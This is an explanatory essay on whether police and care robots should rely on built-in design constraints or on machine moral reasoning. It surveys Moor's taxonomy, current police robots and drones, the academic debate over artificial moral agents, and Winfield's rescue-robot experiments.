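# Built-in constraints or moral reasoning: designing robots for policing and other sensitive settings

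## Implicit and explicit ethical agents, and the robots police use now

Machine ethics is a field, shared between philosophy and computer science, that studies how machines ought to behave towards people and how designers can get them to behave that way. A robot may behave acceptably because its designers removed the harmful options in advance, or because it holds some representation of right and wrong and uses it to select actions. The difference matters most for people who have little say in their encounter with the robot, such as a driver at a police stop, a patient with dementia or a pupil in a classroom. Police work is a good place to begin because police forces already use a fair number of robots and the worst outcomes, injury and death at the hands of the state, are easy to identify.

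### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Many later writers use the vocabulary of James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College. He sorted machines into four levels in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006). He restated the scheme in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) and again, for general readers, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

The lowest level is the ethical impact agent, which is any machine whose operation has good or bad consequences for people, whether or not anyone planned for them. Moor's everyday example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. A more serious example is the robot jockey, which reduced the need for boys to ride racing camels in Qatar.

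An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into its design. The standard example is the cash machine, which must hand over the right amount, checks that the account holds the money, and often limits daily withdrawals. No part of it represents honesty or theft. The autopilot is another of the 2006 examples, and Moor later added the cockpit devices that warn pilots of nearby ground or of another plane on a collision path. He describes all this as "a kind of built in virtue", which comes from programming and hardware rather than from habit, as a person's would. Programming can also make a machine an implicit unethical agent, as when a virus makes a home computer send out spam.

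Explicit ethical agents identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. In Moor's phrase, they act from ethics, whereas implicit agents only act according to it. In 2007 he called such robots futuristic and illustrated them with Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which check three laws before they act. The next level up is the full ethical agent, for which the model case is a normal adult human. Such an agent makes and justifies moral judgements and has consciousness, intentions and free will.

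The roboticist Alan Winfield uses two knives to explain the two lower levels in *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015). A sharp knife, which is good for both surgery and murder, is an ethical impact agent. The blunt plastic knife that comes with airline food is an implicit ethical agent, because it was designed to do less damage in the wrong hands. Winfield considers most robots ethical impact agents, but he counts those that stop when a person walks in front of them as implicit ethical agents.

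It is odd to call a knife an agent. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) notes that one can dispute whether even an autopilot is an agent, and it prefers to speak of ethical machines. The choice of term matters little to a designer, but it does matter whether the ethics is in the machine's limits or in something the machine computes. Moor himself did not think this boundary was sharp, and wrote in 2007 that the difference between implicit and explicit agents "may in some cases be only a matter of degree".

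A hospital robot that carries medicines along a corridor and halts whenever its sensors detect an object within a metre is clearly an implicit agent. If its makers then have it slow down earlier for anyone with a walking frame, it is still following a fixed reflex, though one that depends on a category with some moral content. If they also have it weigh the delay to a patient waiting for a drug against how much it may frighten the person in the corridor, it is comparing ethical considerations, and most people would call it explicit. Nobody can say exactly when it became explicit, but the engineer now has to justify something different. A fixed stopping distance requires evidence that the sensor and the brakes work, whereas the weighing requires a defence of the weights.

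Moor's implicit category is also rather wide. It includes both a ground-proximity alarm, which a pilot can ignore, and a cash machine's daily limit, which no customer can exceed. Anyone who has to buy or judge a police robot needs a narrower sense, in which an implicit ethical agent is a machine that behaves acceptably because its design leaves it unable to do forbidden things. A buyer can check whether a robot has this inability, which also lends itself to formal definition.

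Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote *Moral Machines*, distinguish operational from functional morality by what designers can foresee. A machine has operational morality as long as its designers can anticipate every situation it will meet and program the response, as they might for Yale Scientific's example of a care robot whose patient refuses medication. Once designers can no longer predict how the system will behave with new inputs, it needs functional morality, which Philosophy Now's *The Conscience Of The Machine* describes as a capacity to make moral assessments of its own.

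### Design constraints and use rules

Moor's scheme does not distinguish between design constraints and use rules, a difference that matters a great deal in procurement. A design constraint is a limit in a robot's hardware or software that prevents it from performing an action. A use rule is a law, policy or contract term that prohibits people from using a robot for something it is still able to do.

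Suppose two police departments both want unarmed robots. The first buys a robot with no weapon mount and no circuit for firing a gun. The second buys one with a general-purpose mounting rail and forbids officers to fit a weapon to it. On an ordinary day the two robots behave identically. But a commander who faces a gunman can quickly waive the second department's policy, and a new chief can rewrite it. To arm the first department's robot, someone would usually have to rebuild it. An officer might still manage to attach a gun with strong tape, so the missing mount is not an absolute guarantee, but it does not depend on anyone's continued good intentions.

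Public statements often don't distinguish between the two. When Seattle's police introduced a four-legged robot in November 2026, they said that it can't be equipped with weapons, according to TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026). "Can't" might mean that the hardware has no place for a weapon, that the manufacturer's terms prohibit one, or that the department has decided against it. Owners can attach many different payloads and sensors to the robot, a feature that a customer praises on the website of its maker, Boston Dynamics. A city council therefore has good reason to ask which of these meanings the police intend.

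### Bomb robots and robot dogs

How much a robot decides depends on its mode of operation. In teleoperation, a person at a distance chooses each action. In supervised autonomy, the robot carries out a task while a person watches and can override it. In unsupervised patrol, nobody follows each movement, and people are involved only when they review the robot's recordings or respond to an alert. These labels fit particular functions better than whole machines, since the same robot may balance on its own, follow a route under supervision, and need a person to control every movement of its arm.

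Police have long used bomb-disposal robots, which are operated almost entirely by remote control. Seattle's Arson/Bomb Squad, the only full-time bomb squad in Washington State, handles about 200 chemical, biological or explosive incidents a year, according to the Seattle Police Foundation's *Arson Bomb Squad Robot*. KIRO 7's *Seattle Police unveil new 4-legged robot for arson, bomb investigations* (2026) reports that, besides its new robot, the squad has five that run on treads, and that some of its older machines date back nearly 20 years. Keith Lovendale, chief executive of the firm RADeCO, describes a tracked robot as "basically a mechatronic device that carries a camera someplace". He was speaking to Boston Dynamics, which sells the legged alternative, but the description is fair. Tracked robots work well on flat floors and badly on stairs; one squad had to carry its 500-pound robot up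 a flight of steps during an operation. They are morally simple because the technician is responsible for whatever the robot's arm does.

The alternative is Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. Seattle's weighs less than 100 pounds, climbs stairs, and has a 360-degree camera, a microphone and an arm. An operator up to a mile away can find a door handle, open the door, send the robot in, and then work the arm manually to lift a suspect device into a safe container. The police say the robot does not use facial recognition or use AI to make independent decisions. A federal emergency-management grant covered its $360,000 price, and the city council approved the grant in April 2026 after a privacy and security review. The base model starts at around $100,000, according to Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025). The department already plans to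 buy another robot but has not said why it needs one or how often it has sent out the first, TechSpot reports.

Spot does more on its own than a tracked robot. The operator steers, while onboard software places the feet and keeps the body upright. On its page *Your partner in public safety*, Boston Dynamics contrasts Spot with most robots in the industry, which simply take their actions from an operator. Its Autowalk function lets Spot repeat a route it has already been led through, and Bloomberg lists maintenance checks and gas-leak detection among the jobs it can do autonomously. These are mostly jobs for factories and power plants, and police incidents are different. In Hyannis, Massachusetts, in 2024, a man took his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. A state trooper operated the Spot that cornered him, and police followed with tear gas. "The suspect was stunned," the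 trooper said afterwards. The robot kept itself upright, but a person made every important decision, including the decision to use an unarmed machine to put pressure on a frightened and dangerous man.

Other forces use Spot in much the same way. The Portland area's explosives unit, in Oregon, has one (Portland Police Bureau, *Area Police Agencies Introduce Advanced 4-Legged Robot*). ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, has a contract to use Spot in places that could be hazardous to people, such as tunnels under the southwestern border (Terpstra, 2026, *New records detail ICE's plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'*). Western Australia's police bomb robots include a Spot, which goes in first to inspect the scene while its driver watches live video from its camera. It may also carry the object to another robot for disposal, Gizmodo Australia reports. Public acceptance has been uneven.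 New York's police began using a modified Spot in 2020, ended the $94,000 lease in 2021 after a backlash, and brought the robot back two years later.

### Patrol robots and drones

Of the robots police use now, patrol robots act most independently in practice but have so far produced the fewest results. On July 25, 2025, the city of Dublin, Ohio, put a K5 robot from the Californian company Knightscope in a parking garage. It was a little over five feet tall and weighed about 400 pounds, with two wheels and, according to Futurism's Frank Landymore, no limbs. A sign asked drivers to yield to it. The city ended the programme on May 12, 2026. Vugrincic (2026) reports in *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year* that in nearly ten months the robot identified no criminal incidents, issued no tickets and helped with no arrests. Dublin had paid $128,080 for a year of two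 robots, one of which it never deployed, and expected $60,532 back. That would leave a cost of $67,548, or about $230 for each day of patrol.

Dublin's experience is fairly typical. Reporters at Proof News found evidence of at least 21 security-robot deployments since 2015 and determined that at least 13 of them had ended, according to 404 Media's *The roboguard revolution is short circuiting*. One was a Knightscope robot that patrolled the Times Square subway station at night, which New York dropped when the pilot expired in 2024. On this kind of patrol, software controls where the robot goes, but people decide what to do about anything its cameras pick up. The robot cannot detain or strike anyone except by driving into them. Its designer has to prevent such collisions with the automatic stop that Winfield used as his example of an implicit ethical agent.

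Autonomy is spreading fastest in drones. In a "drone as first responder" programme, a police department keeps camera drones on launchpads around a city and sends one to the scene of an emergency call, often ahead of the officers. US rules normally confine a drone to the area its pilot can see, so every such programme needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). By February 2026 more than 1,000 public safety agencies, including fire and emergency services, had a waiver, according to Techdirt's *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF (2025), a digital-rights group, recorded that the FAA granted 976 of these waivers from 2018 to April 2025, then simplified the process and approved 410 in two months. By the following February, the FAA had issued more waivers under the simplified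 process than in the previous seven years together. Both publications are critical of police surveillance, but the counts come from the FAA. The counts overstate the number of drones in the air, since an agency can hold a waiver without having started a programme. Some cities are only starting, such as Bellevue, near Seattle, whose council funded a one-year pilot in September 2026, as KIRO 7's *Bellevue expands use of drones for city's first responders* (2026) reports.

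Until recently a human pilot had to fly the drone to the scene. Newer systems launch and navigate by themselves, and one operator can supervise several drones at once. This is supervised autonomy, but the operator has less attention for each drone as the number grows. A dispatcher or software assigns a drone to a call, and the operator turns to it once it arrives. Advocates say the drones give officers situational awareness on their way to a dangerous scene. But an analysis of the programme in Chula Vista, California, cited by Techdirt, found many flights to low-risk calls about homeless people, mental health or loud music.

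### What to build in as autonomy grows

On the whole, the robots that police use in 2026 make no moral choices. They balance, navigate and record, and people decide the rest. They are still ethical impact agents, and the drone shows how much harm they can do without making moral choices. As it flies from a rooftop to an address, its camera records back gardens and upper windows along the way, though no one chose to film the people there. EFF asks for clear policies on when the cameras should be off, which would be use rules. A manufacturer could instead lock the camera on the horizon until the drone reaches the address, so the operator wouldn't have to remember a policy.

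Harder cases arise when software takes over decisions that the operator makes now. For example, a drone may be able to follow only one of two people running from a burglary, or a robot dog may be advancing on a man with a knife as he backs towards a child. Moor expected that growing autonomy would oblige designers to supply more and more ethical capability, and he wrote in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* that those who stop at implicit ethical agents are "content with too little". But he also thought that a robot's competence does not settle who should decide. A robot might be able to choose a woman's next meal, for instance, and she would still be right to want to choose it herself. So for each decision that passes from the operator to the software, a designer has to decide whether to remove the bad options, give the robot some means of judging between the options, or hand the decision back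 to a person.

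## Reasons for constraints over moral reasoning in the machine, and the replies

Philosophers and roboticists have argued for about twenty years over whether anyone should build explicit ethical agents, which most of them call artificial moral agents. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) make one of the fullest cases against building them in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They reject seven reasons that machine ethicists have given for building such machines, and propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics. They shift the burden of proof to those who want to add moral reasoning, who must show what it is for if a safe and reliable robot already does the job.

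In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, a group of eight machine ethicists and commentators, replied to each reason in turn, often disagreeing with one another. Formosa and Ryan, a philosopher and a computer scientist, then defended artificial moral agents at length in *Making Moral Machines* (2021).

### Whether safety is enough

Preventing harm is the reason that matters most for police robots. Machine ethicists argue that robots need moral reasoning because they will be able to hurt people, and would hurt fewer of them if they could recognise moral problems. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept only that robots will be able to hurt people. Lawnmowers and lifts can hurt people too, and engineers dealt with that by fitting blade guards and door sensors. Other machines are kept out of certain places, as chainsaws are kept out of day-care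 centres. If the same methods work for robots, preventing harm requires only safety engineering. Calling the result "moral" would mislead people, who might come to believe that the robot cares about them.

The best reply is that a safe robot can still do wrong. Fabio Fossa, a philosopher among the eight, imagines a robot of the distant future that feeds a very weak patient whose mind is clear. When she decides to stop eating and die, the robot keeps feeding her. It does this safely, but most people would say it has wronged her. A designer who thinks only of injuries will therefore include too few constraints. The designer could fix this without giving the robot moral reasoning, by making it unable to feed anyone who refuses. Moral reasoning becomes more appealing when a refusal is hard to interpret, as when a patient with dementia pushes the spoon away because she does not recognise it.

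Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who are developing an eldercare robot guided by ethical principles, go further. They argue that acting ethically means taking the best action, which sometimes harms someone. A robot minding a small child might rightly push him over to stop him running in front of a speeding car, and a robot that cannot push people would let him run. Constraints have the same drawback in police work, where a robot that cannot use force cannot pull an attacker off his victim. Whoever buys such a robot is betting that the rescues it misses will matter less than the wrongful injuries it avoids, which seems a good bet as long as a robot might mistake the victim for the attacker.

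Adam Poulsen, another of the eight, thinks a robot can have both constraints and moral reasoning. His example is an autonomous wheelchair with proximity sensors that force it to stop when something is close. He would also let the chair make ethical decisions, such as giving an impatient user control of the steering and speed for the sake of her independence. If she is about to hit someone, the chair locks her out of the controls. The safety constraints always take priority, so the chair can make ethical decisions only among the actions they allow. Poulsen would keep ethical decision-making out of surgical robots altogether, since a change of plan halfway through an operation could injure the patient.

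### The other reasons for building moral machines

Some machine ethicists think moral machines are inevitable, because robots are entering hospitals, homes and armies, where their actions have moral weight. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. A therapy dog works among frail people, and its trainers make sure it is safe, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Similarly, the software Corti analyses emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, but the human operator makes the decision.

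Fossa objects that Corti only assists. He argues that if a task takes moral judgement when a person does it, automating the whole task hands that judgement to the machine, even if nobody planned it. He is right, but full automation is a choice. A police department can automate a drone's flight to an address and still leave a person to decide whether to follow someone home. That option disappears only where events move too fast for anyone to step in, as Ben Byford says of self-driving cars.

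Another common argument for giving robots morals is that the public will trust and accept them more readily. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that people also accept phones that track them, which does not make the tracking acceptable. They argue that if the public is meant to trust the algorithm, its makers should open it to scrutiny; if the designers, they need a code of conduct; and if the process, it needs standards and certificates. None of these measures requires a robot that reasons about ethics. The two authors also find it inconsistent to promote such robots both as trustworthy and as a remedy for machines too complex to predict.

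Erica Neely replies that people aren't transparent or perfectly consistent, yet they trust one another because of how they usually behave. That may describe trust between an old woman and the care robot she lives with, but it doesn't help a driver at a police stop, who has never met the robot and can't walk away.

A robot with moral judgement might refuse to help people do wrong. In the film *Robot & Frank* (2012), a retired burglar persuades his robot, which lacks such judgement, to help him steal. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that misuse is often hard to define and that a robot which refuses orders limits its user's freedom. They describe a woman who has been drinking and tries to drive away from a violent partner, but the breathalyser in her car prevents the engine from starting.

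This example actually counts against constraints. An ordinary breathalyser lock is a design constraint, and it fails her because it cannot take her reasons into account. The roboticist Alan Winfield gives a stronger answer to the misuse argument, warning that moral code is itself a target for hackers. In his laboratory, changing less than one line of code turned an ethical robot into an aggressive one, whereas a hacker cannot add a weapon mount to a robot by changing its code.

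Some enthusiasts expect machines to be better moral reasoners than people because machines would be impartial and never tire. The roboticist Ronald Arkin similarly argues that military robots programmed with the laws of war would not rape or pillage. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins respond that "better" requires a standard of moral truth, and that philosophers disagree about how anyone could know one. If a machine did discover new moral truths, people would have to take them on faith. People who left their moral decisions to it might also lose the skill of making them.

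Alejandro Rosas, a philosopher in Bogotá, thinks this standard is too high. He argues that human rights and democratic law already set a minimum that most people accept, and that people usually violate it out of selfishness or loyalty to their own group, motives that nobody has to build into a robot. This reply is appealing where police officers are biased. But a robot has no motive to pillage whether or not it reasons about ethics, so Arkin's example supports a robot without moral reasoning just as well. Bias can also enter through the data from which a machine learns.

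The last of the seven reasons is that trying to build moral machines will teach us about human morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt this, because emotion, circumstance and evolution shape people's moral behaviour more than ethical theory does. Winfield defends the research as science, on the principle that we understand what we can build. Even if he is right, this is a reason to fund laboratory research and is irrelevant to a police department choosing a robot.

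### When the domain stops being narrow

The argument from complexity, which underlies Wallach and Allen's functional morality, is harder to dismiss. They reason that designers can't program responses to situations they haven't foreseen, so a complex robot in ordinary human surroundings must be able to work out its own. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would restrict the robot's surroundings instead. The designers of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, couldn't predict its next move, but this didn't matter because it could only play Go.

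Rosas agrees that this works as long as the domain is narrow. An implicit ethical agent follows rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x; if the facts are p′, do x′". The programmers have already applied the ethical principles in choosing the rules, so the robot only needs to get the facts right. Rosas argues that such a design is always possible when the robot deals with a limited range of facts and a manageable number of moral rules, as in banking and much of health care. He would even handle the crash dilemmas of self-driving cars this way, with rules taken from the law.

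The method fails for a robot that moves about freely and can learn about any subject. Such a robot would discover more ways of doing harm than anyone could write rules for, and if its designers kept moral rules from it, it might learn to avoid only harm to itself. Rosas also allows for cases in between, such as a care robot that may need some moral reasoning to make a patient feel cared for, even though its domain is narrow.

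Police work may not be narrow in this sense. Even in a parking garage, a driver may have a seizure or a child may hide behind a car. But the patrol robot's actions are less varied than the situations it may meet. If it can only drive slowly, stop, record and call a person, a few rules will cover most of what it does, however strange the events around it. Police cannot choose what happens at an incident, so they can keep the robot's domain narrow more dependably by limiting what it can do than by limiting where it goes.

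In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* (2016), the roboticist Scheutz argues that such precautions can't be enough, because designers can't imagine every use and setting. He adds that a precaution may itself do harm in a setting nobody imagined. For example, a cat jumps onto a stationary robot vacuum cleaner and sprains an ankle leaping off when it starts up. In a warehouse, a delivery robot's obstacle avoidance makes it stop suddenly as a worker dashes past, and he runs into it.

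Scheutz then shows, step by step, why a list of forbidden actions does not solve the problem. Take a robot that does action A whenever it is in situation S. If A is wrong in S, the designer can put A in a set of impermissible actions, Imp, and have the robot check the set before it acts. The robot may now do nothing at all, which can also be wrong, so the designer adds "no action" to Imp. The robot must then choose from the permissible actions that remain:

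Perm(S) = {A : A is applicable in S and A is not in Imp}

The robot picks the action in Perm(S) with the highest utility, which is its score on the scale the robot uses to compare actions. But sometimes every option, including inaction, is in Imp, so Perm(S) is empty and the robot has no action to pick. The designer could have the robot take the highest-scoring action of all, but an ordinary utility score doesn't reflect how serious a wrong is. If the designer adds moral values to the score, they are weighed against everything else in it. A robot might then call for help and wait beside a badly wounded man because carrying him to hospital would use too much energy.

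Scheutz's most realistic case concerns a home-care robot that must consult a remote supervisor before giving any medicine. The patient wakes in terrible pain and asks for a painkiller that the robot knows won't harm her. The wireless connection is down, so the robot must either break its rule or leave her to suffer. A human carer might give her the drug and justify it to the supervisor afterwards. Scheutz concludes that robots need explicit representations of norms and values, and the ability to reason with them.

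Scheutz has shown that constraints will sometimes fail, but not that moral reasoning would fail less often. A robot that reasons morally would face the same surprises with the same sensors. If the vacuum cleaner never detected the cat, moral reasoning could not have helped it. He also concedes that nobody yet knows what human moral competence consists of. In the painkiller case, a simpler remedy is for the supervisor to approve an emergency dose in advance. His point about inaction is harder to answer. Designers of constrained robots usually rely on a safe default such as stopping and calling a person, but a police robot that stops in a doorway may block the paramedics. Designers have to work out a safe default for each setting, and some settings may not have one.

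A related objection is that the most important norms are too vague to hard-code. In *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, a US Army Research Laboratory note, St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018) cite the law of war, under which expected harm to civilians may not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. They call this "subject to much interpretation". Any fixed limit would lose part of the meaning of "excessive", so a robot that has to respect the norm seems to need judgement.

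But a constraint can keep a robot within a norm without reproducing the norm. A robot with no means of using force will never use excessive force, and its designer doesn't have to define "excessive". However, the robot also can't use the force that the norm would permit. If a department wants that force available, the norm's vagueness is a good reason to keep the decision with a trained person, since a machine that reasons about ethics also has to interpret "excessive".

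### Checking a machine's judgement and agreeing on its ethics

A police force ought to know how a robot will behave before it deploys the robot among the public. A constraint forbids a specific action, so testers can try to provoke that action and see whether it ever occurs. Moral judgement is harder to test because the right answer changes with the details of the case, and experts may dispute it. The force therefore has better grounds for relying on a constraint.

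The difficulty is worse when a machine's decisions are opaque. *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (Aijaz, 2026) lists five grounds on which an outsider could challenge a machine's moral decision, including the lack of an explanation. Aijaz regards these machines as black boxes and thinks even experts find it almost impossible to work out what led to a given decision.

The charge of opacity applies only to some designs. The Andersons derive a written principle from cases on which applied ethicists agree, and that principle governs all of the machine's behaviour. Anyone who questions an action can inspect the principle and the cases behind it. This is a good reply to the charge, but testers still have to check whether the machine has interpreted the situation correctly when it applies the principle. A constraint that depends on sensors, such as never driving into a person, has the same weakness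 to a smaller degree. Building the robot without a weapon mount avoids the weakness, because that constraint doesn't depend on perception.

Another problem is deciding whose ethics to install. According to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, the philosopher Ryan Tonkens argues that a moral machine needs an ethical theory, that universal agreement on a theory is impossible, and that trying to build such a machine is therefore moot. Formosa and Ryan reply that people who disagree about theory still agree about a great deal. Every plausible theory condemns killing for fun, and there is broad, though not universal, consensus on the rules of war and the principles of medical ethics.

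Constraints have the same problem, since somebody has to choose what to forbid, but they require less agreement. A utilitarian and a Kantian who could never agree on how a robot should weigh one life against another may still agree that it should not carry a gun. The Andersons, two of the field's leading advocates, would not let machines act autonomously in any domain where there is no consensus about right conduct. Under that rule, much of the police's use of force would be left to people.

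### Deference, and decisions that only people should make

Most proposals for moral machines keep a person in charge, which helps only if that person exercises judgement. *Artificial Moral Agents* (Reiter, Norman and colleagues, 2025) reviews work by Bonnefon and colleagues, who argue that delegating a moral decision to a machine can put psychological distance between the person and the potential victims, even when the machine decides as the person would have. An operator who feels less responsible will check the machine's decisions less carefully, so human oversight weakens when the machine appears to have done the moral thinking already.

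The usual reply is that people do not hand over everything to machines. Neely notes that she still does some arithmetic herself even though she owns a calculator, and Poulsen recalls Socrates' fear that writing would ruin people's memories. Neither comparison fits an officer who has a few seconds to decide and a screen that recommends one option. A teleoperated robot also separates an officer from the person in front of the robot, so distance is not unique to moral machines. But a robot that merely stops does not give its operator a moral verdict to use as an excuse.

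Other critics hold that people should make some decisions no matter how well a machine could make them. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues, in van Wynsberghe and Robbins' summary, that people will own robots and be responsible for them, so designers should avoid making robots moral agents. Asaro, in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (2006), places robots on a continuum from amoral tools to fully autonomous moral agents. He expects robots to move along it slowly, and warns that if we treat them as moral agents too early, people will avoid responsibility for what they do through robots. He thinks robot ethics should aim first to prevent harm and address the moral status of robots second.

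Sharkey (2020), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, considers two responses to the limits of current robots. Researchers can continue trying to make robots behave ethically, or society can keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence. Sharkey sees value in both but calls the second "the more responsible choice".

St Amant and colleagues argue that holding the robot itself responsible would not work. They imagine John, who knows right from wrong but cannot care about anything. Punishment might change John's behaviour, but we would still worry about letting him loose among people. A robot is in the same position. It is also hard to tell which robot committed the act. The machine that investigators find may be an exact copy, may have received new software since, or may have done most of its computing on distant servers.

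The argument is that anyone who decides to detain or injure a person must be able to answer for it, and since a robot cannot, it should not make such decisions. The best reply is to separate moral reasoning from moral responsibility. The survey *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that many writers use "artificial moral agent" in an undemanding sense, borrowed from software engineering, in which questions of responsibility and rights do not arise. The Andersons want the designers and builders to take the blame, which leaves legal liability open but does not require the robot to be guilty. This reply succeeds against anyone who objects to moral computation as such. It is less convincing to someone a robot has detained, who may want a person to have considered the case beforehand, as well as someone to hold legally liable afterwards.

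### Refusing to work with police at all

Williams and Haring, in *No Justice, No Robots* (2023), maintain that no design, whether it relies on constraints or moral reasoning, can make a police robot acceptable in the United States, even for bomb disposal. They define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable because of justified beliefs that the other party has suitable dispositions, and they argue that roboticists should collaborate only where they have such trust. They conclude that roboticists should refuse to work with American police because policing there does not deserve this trust, given its roots in slave patrols and the suppression of labour, its financial incentives to make drug arrests, and its weak accountability.

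They illustrate this with Rita, an imaginary roboticist. If she builds a delivery robot for a hospital, she can ignore the possibility that staff will use it to push patients downstairs, because she has no reason to think they would want to. But if she builds a bomb-disposal robot with a police lieutenant, she has to remember that police in Maine used a robot to blow up a mentally ill man's home in 2018. Even if the lieutenant is honest and the robot is never misused, her work lends the police respectability and may make students from communities the police have mistreated less likely to enter robotics.

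Williams and Haring reply to those who would wait for reform that reforms tend to give police more money and a larger role without changing how they behave. For instance, when New York reduced marijuana possession to a minor violation, police used stop-and-frisk to make more arrests for it. Williams and Haring would rather have social workers and other non-police services take over the useful tasks, and they want roboticists to campaign to abolish the police.

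Design constraints answer only part of this. A robot that cannot carry explosives removes one kind of misuse, but it makes the police look just as respectable. The argument's weaker part is its assumption that roboticists can keep robots from the police by refusing to help. Williams and Haring say that robots are special-purpose machines which police will struggle to acquire and use without roboticists' cooperation. Yet police use the same Spot robot as factories, and by Williams and Haring's own figures the Pentagon had passed 700 robots to police by 2016. If police will have robots anyway, a boycott by the most scrupulous engineers leaves the design to others. It also leaves the person next to a suspect package no safer until another service is ready to deal with bombs. The case also rests on one country's history, so it would have to be made again for Western Australia's bomb squad.

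Those who share their distrust but expect the sales to continue have another reason to prefer design constraints to rules about use, because the police would have to enforce those rules on themselves. Williams and Haring report that in Los Angeles just 1% of complaints about police use of force were decided in the civilian's favour.

### Papers from 2025 and 2026

The balance of opinion has moved a little since 2019. Reiter and colleagues reviewed ten papers published between 2017 and 2024 and found one in favour of artificial moral agents, two against and seven neutral. The paper in favour is by Formosa and Ryan. Of the two against, one is by Sharkey and the other by van Wynsberghe and Robbins. A single reviewer chose the papers, largely by following citations, so the count is a rough gauge of opinion. Still, none of the papers in the sample from after 2021 takes a side.

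Recent authors seem more interested in how to control such machines than in whether to have them. Aijaz assumes that moral machines exist, but insists that human decisions take precedence and counts the lack of a human override as grounds for challenging a machine. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a design for agents that learn by trial and reward. One module infers the agent's moral obligations from reasons it has learned, and separate components then guarantee that the agent complies with them. Like Poulsen's wheelchair, the design combines ethical reasoning with hard limits, but its limits enforce the conclusions of that reasoning, while Poulsen's override them. This difference is important for a police buyer because the newer design would enforce a mistaken inference as strictly as a correct one.

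### What would hold against a perfect moral reasoner

If a robot's moral judgement were never wrong, several of the arguments for constraints would no longer apply, because they depend on the faults of present technology: poor perception, biased data, opaque software, and the need to keep a robot's domain narrow. Constraints would also be harder to defend, because the robot with perfect judgement would push the child out of the car's path and give the patient her painkiller, while a constrained robot might do neither.

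Even if the robot were perfect, checking it would remain partly a problem, because the public could not independently verify that it was perfect. Disagreement would also remain a problem, because a correct verdict does not give a machine authority over people who reject its ethics and never agreed to be judged by it. Deference would probably get worse, because an operator has less reason to think for herself when the machine has always been right. Williams and Haring's case would be unaffected, because it concerns the police.

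The claim that people should make certain decisions about people would also hold if robots improved, because it does not depend on machines making mistakes. Moor's point about the woman who wants to choose her own meal applies more strongly to an arrest. A department that prefers constraints only because today's robots are clumsy should expect to reconsider as they improve, but better robots would not give it a reason to do so if it believes that anyone it detains is owed a decision by a person who can answer for it.

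## What robots built to reason about ethics did in experiments

Neither side of this argument has had much evidence from real robots. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* counted 48 ethical machines by 2020. But in 2017, the roboticists Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield knew of only two projects that had put moral principles into a physical robot, the Andersons' and Winfield's own. Winfield's robot chose its actions by predicting their consequences, and he reported how often it failed.

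### Rescuing a robot from a virtual hole

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) used e-pucks, small wheeled robots common in laboratories. One acted as the rescuer and another stood in for a human. The stand-in drove straight ahead, swerved around obstacles and could not detect a hole in its path. The hole, a 60 cm square in a 220 by 180 cm arena, existed only in software. A motion-tracking system gave the rescuer each robot's position and the researchers told it where the hole was, so it did not have to find anything with its own sensors.

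The rescuer could drive to its goal without any ethics. Alongside its ordinary controller, on a laptop, the researchers ran a "consequence engine", a simulator that tried out possible moves before the robot made one. It repeated the same cycle every half second:

1. The tracking system supplied the position and heading of each robot.
2. The engine took about 30 points on a grid around the hole and the goal as places the rescuer might go next.
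3. For each point it simulated the next ten seconds, assuming that the human stand-in would continue in a straight line at its current speed. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so half a second was enough for all 30.
4. It scored how dangerous each outcome was for the rescuer and for the stand-in.
5. An ethical rule selected among the scored moves, and the controller carried out the result.

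Under the rule, if the human would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot took a move that was safe for itself. Otherwise it took the move that was least dangerous for the human. Winfield and colleagues illustrate this with four moves, scored from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |
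| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |

The robot goes right and bumps into her. A robot with a constraint against ever touching a person would have let her fall, as in the Andersons' example of the child and the speeding car.

On its own, the rescuer always avoided the hole. With one human stand-in, it succeeded in every run by driving into the stand-in's path, which triggered the stand-in's own obstacle avoidance and turned it away from danger. The researchers then added a second stand-in, with both heading for the hole from the same distance, and ran the experiment 33 times. In a blog post, Winfield (2014) reports that the rescuer saved one stand-in in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14, although there was clearly time to save one. It would set off towards one stand-in, detect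 the danger to the other and change course, which Winfield calls dithering. The robot chose afresh in each cycle, so nothing committed it to its previous choice. When it did succeed, it was usually because a small difference in starting position or timing led it to detect one stand-in's danger first.

A rule such as "finish the rescue you have started" would probably have prevented most of the 14 failures, but the researchers deliberately left out any such rule because they thought ethicists should write it. The failure rate is therefore poor evidence against ethical robots in general. It is more useful as a warning about testing, because the robot succeeded in every trial with one person to save, and more trials of that kind would not have exposed the fault.

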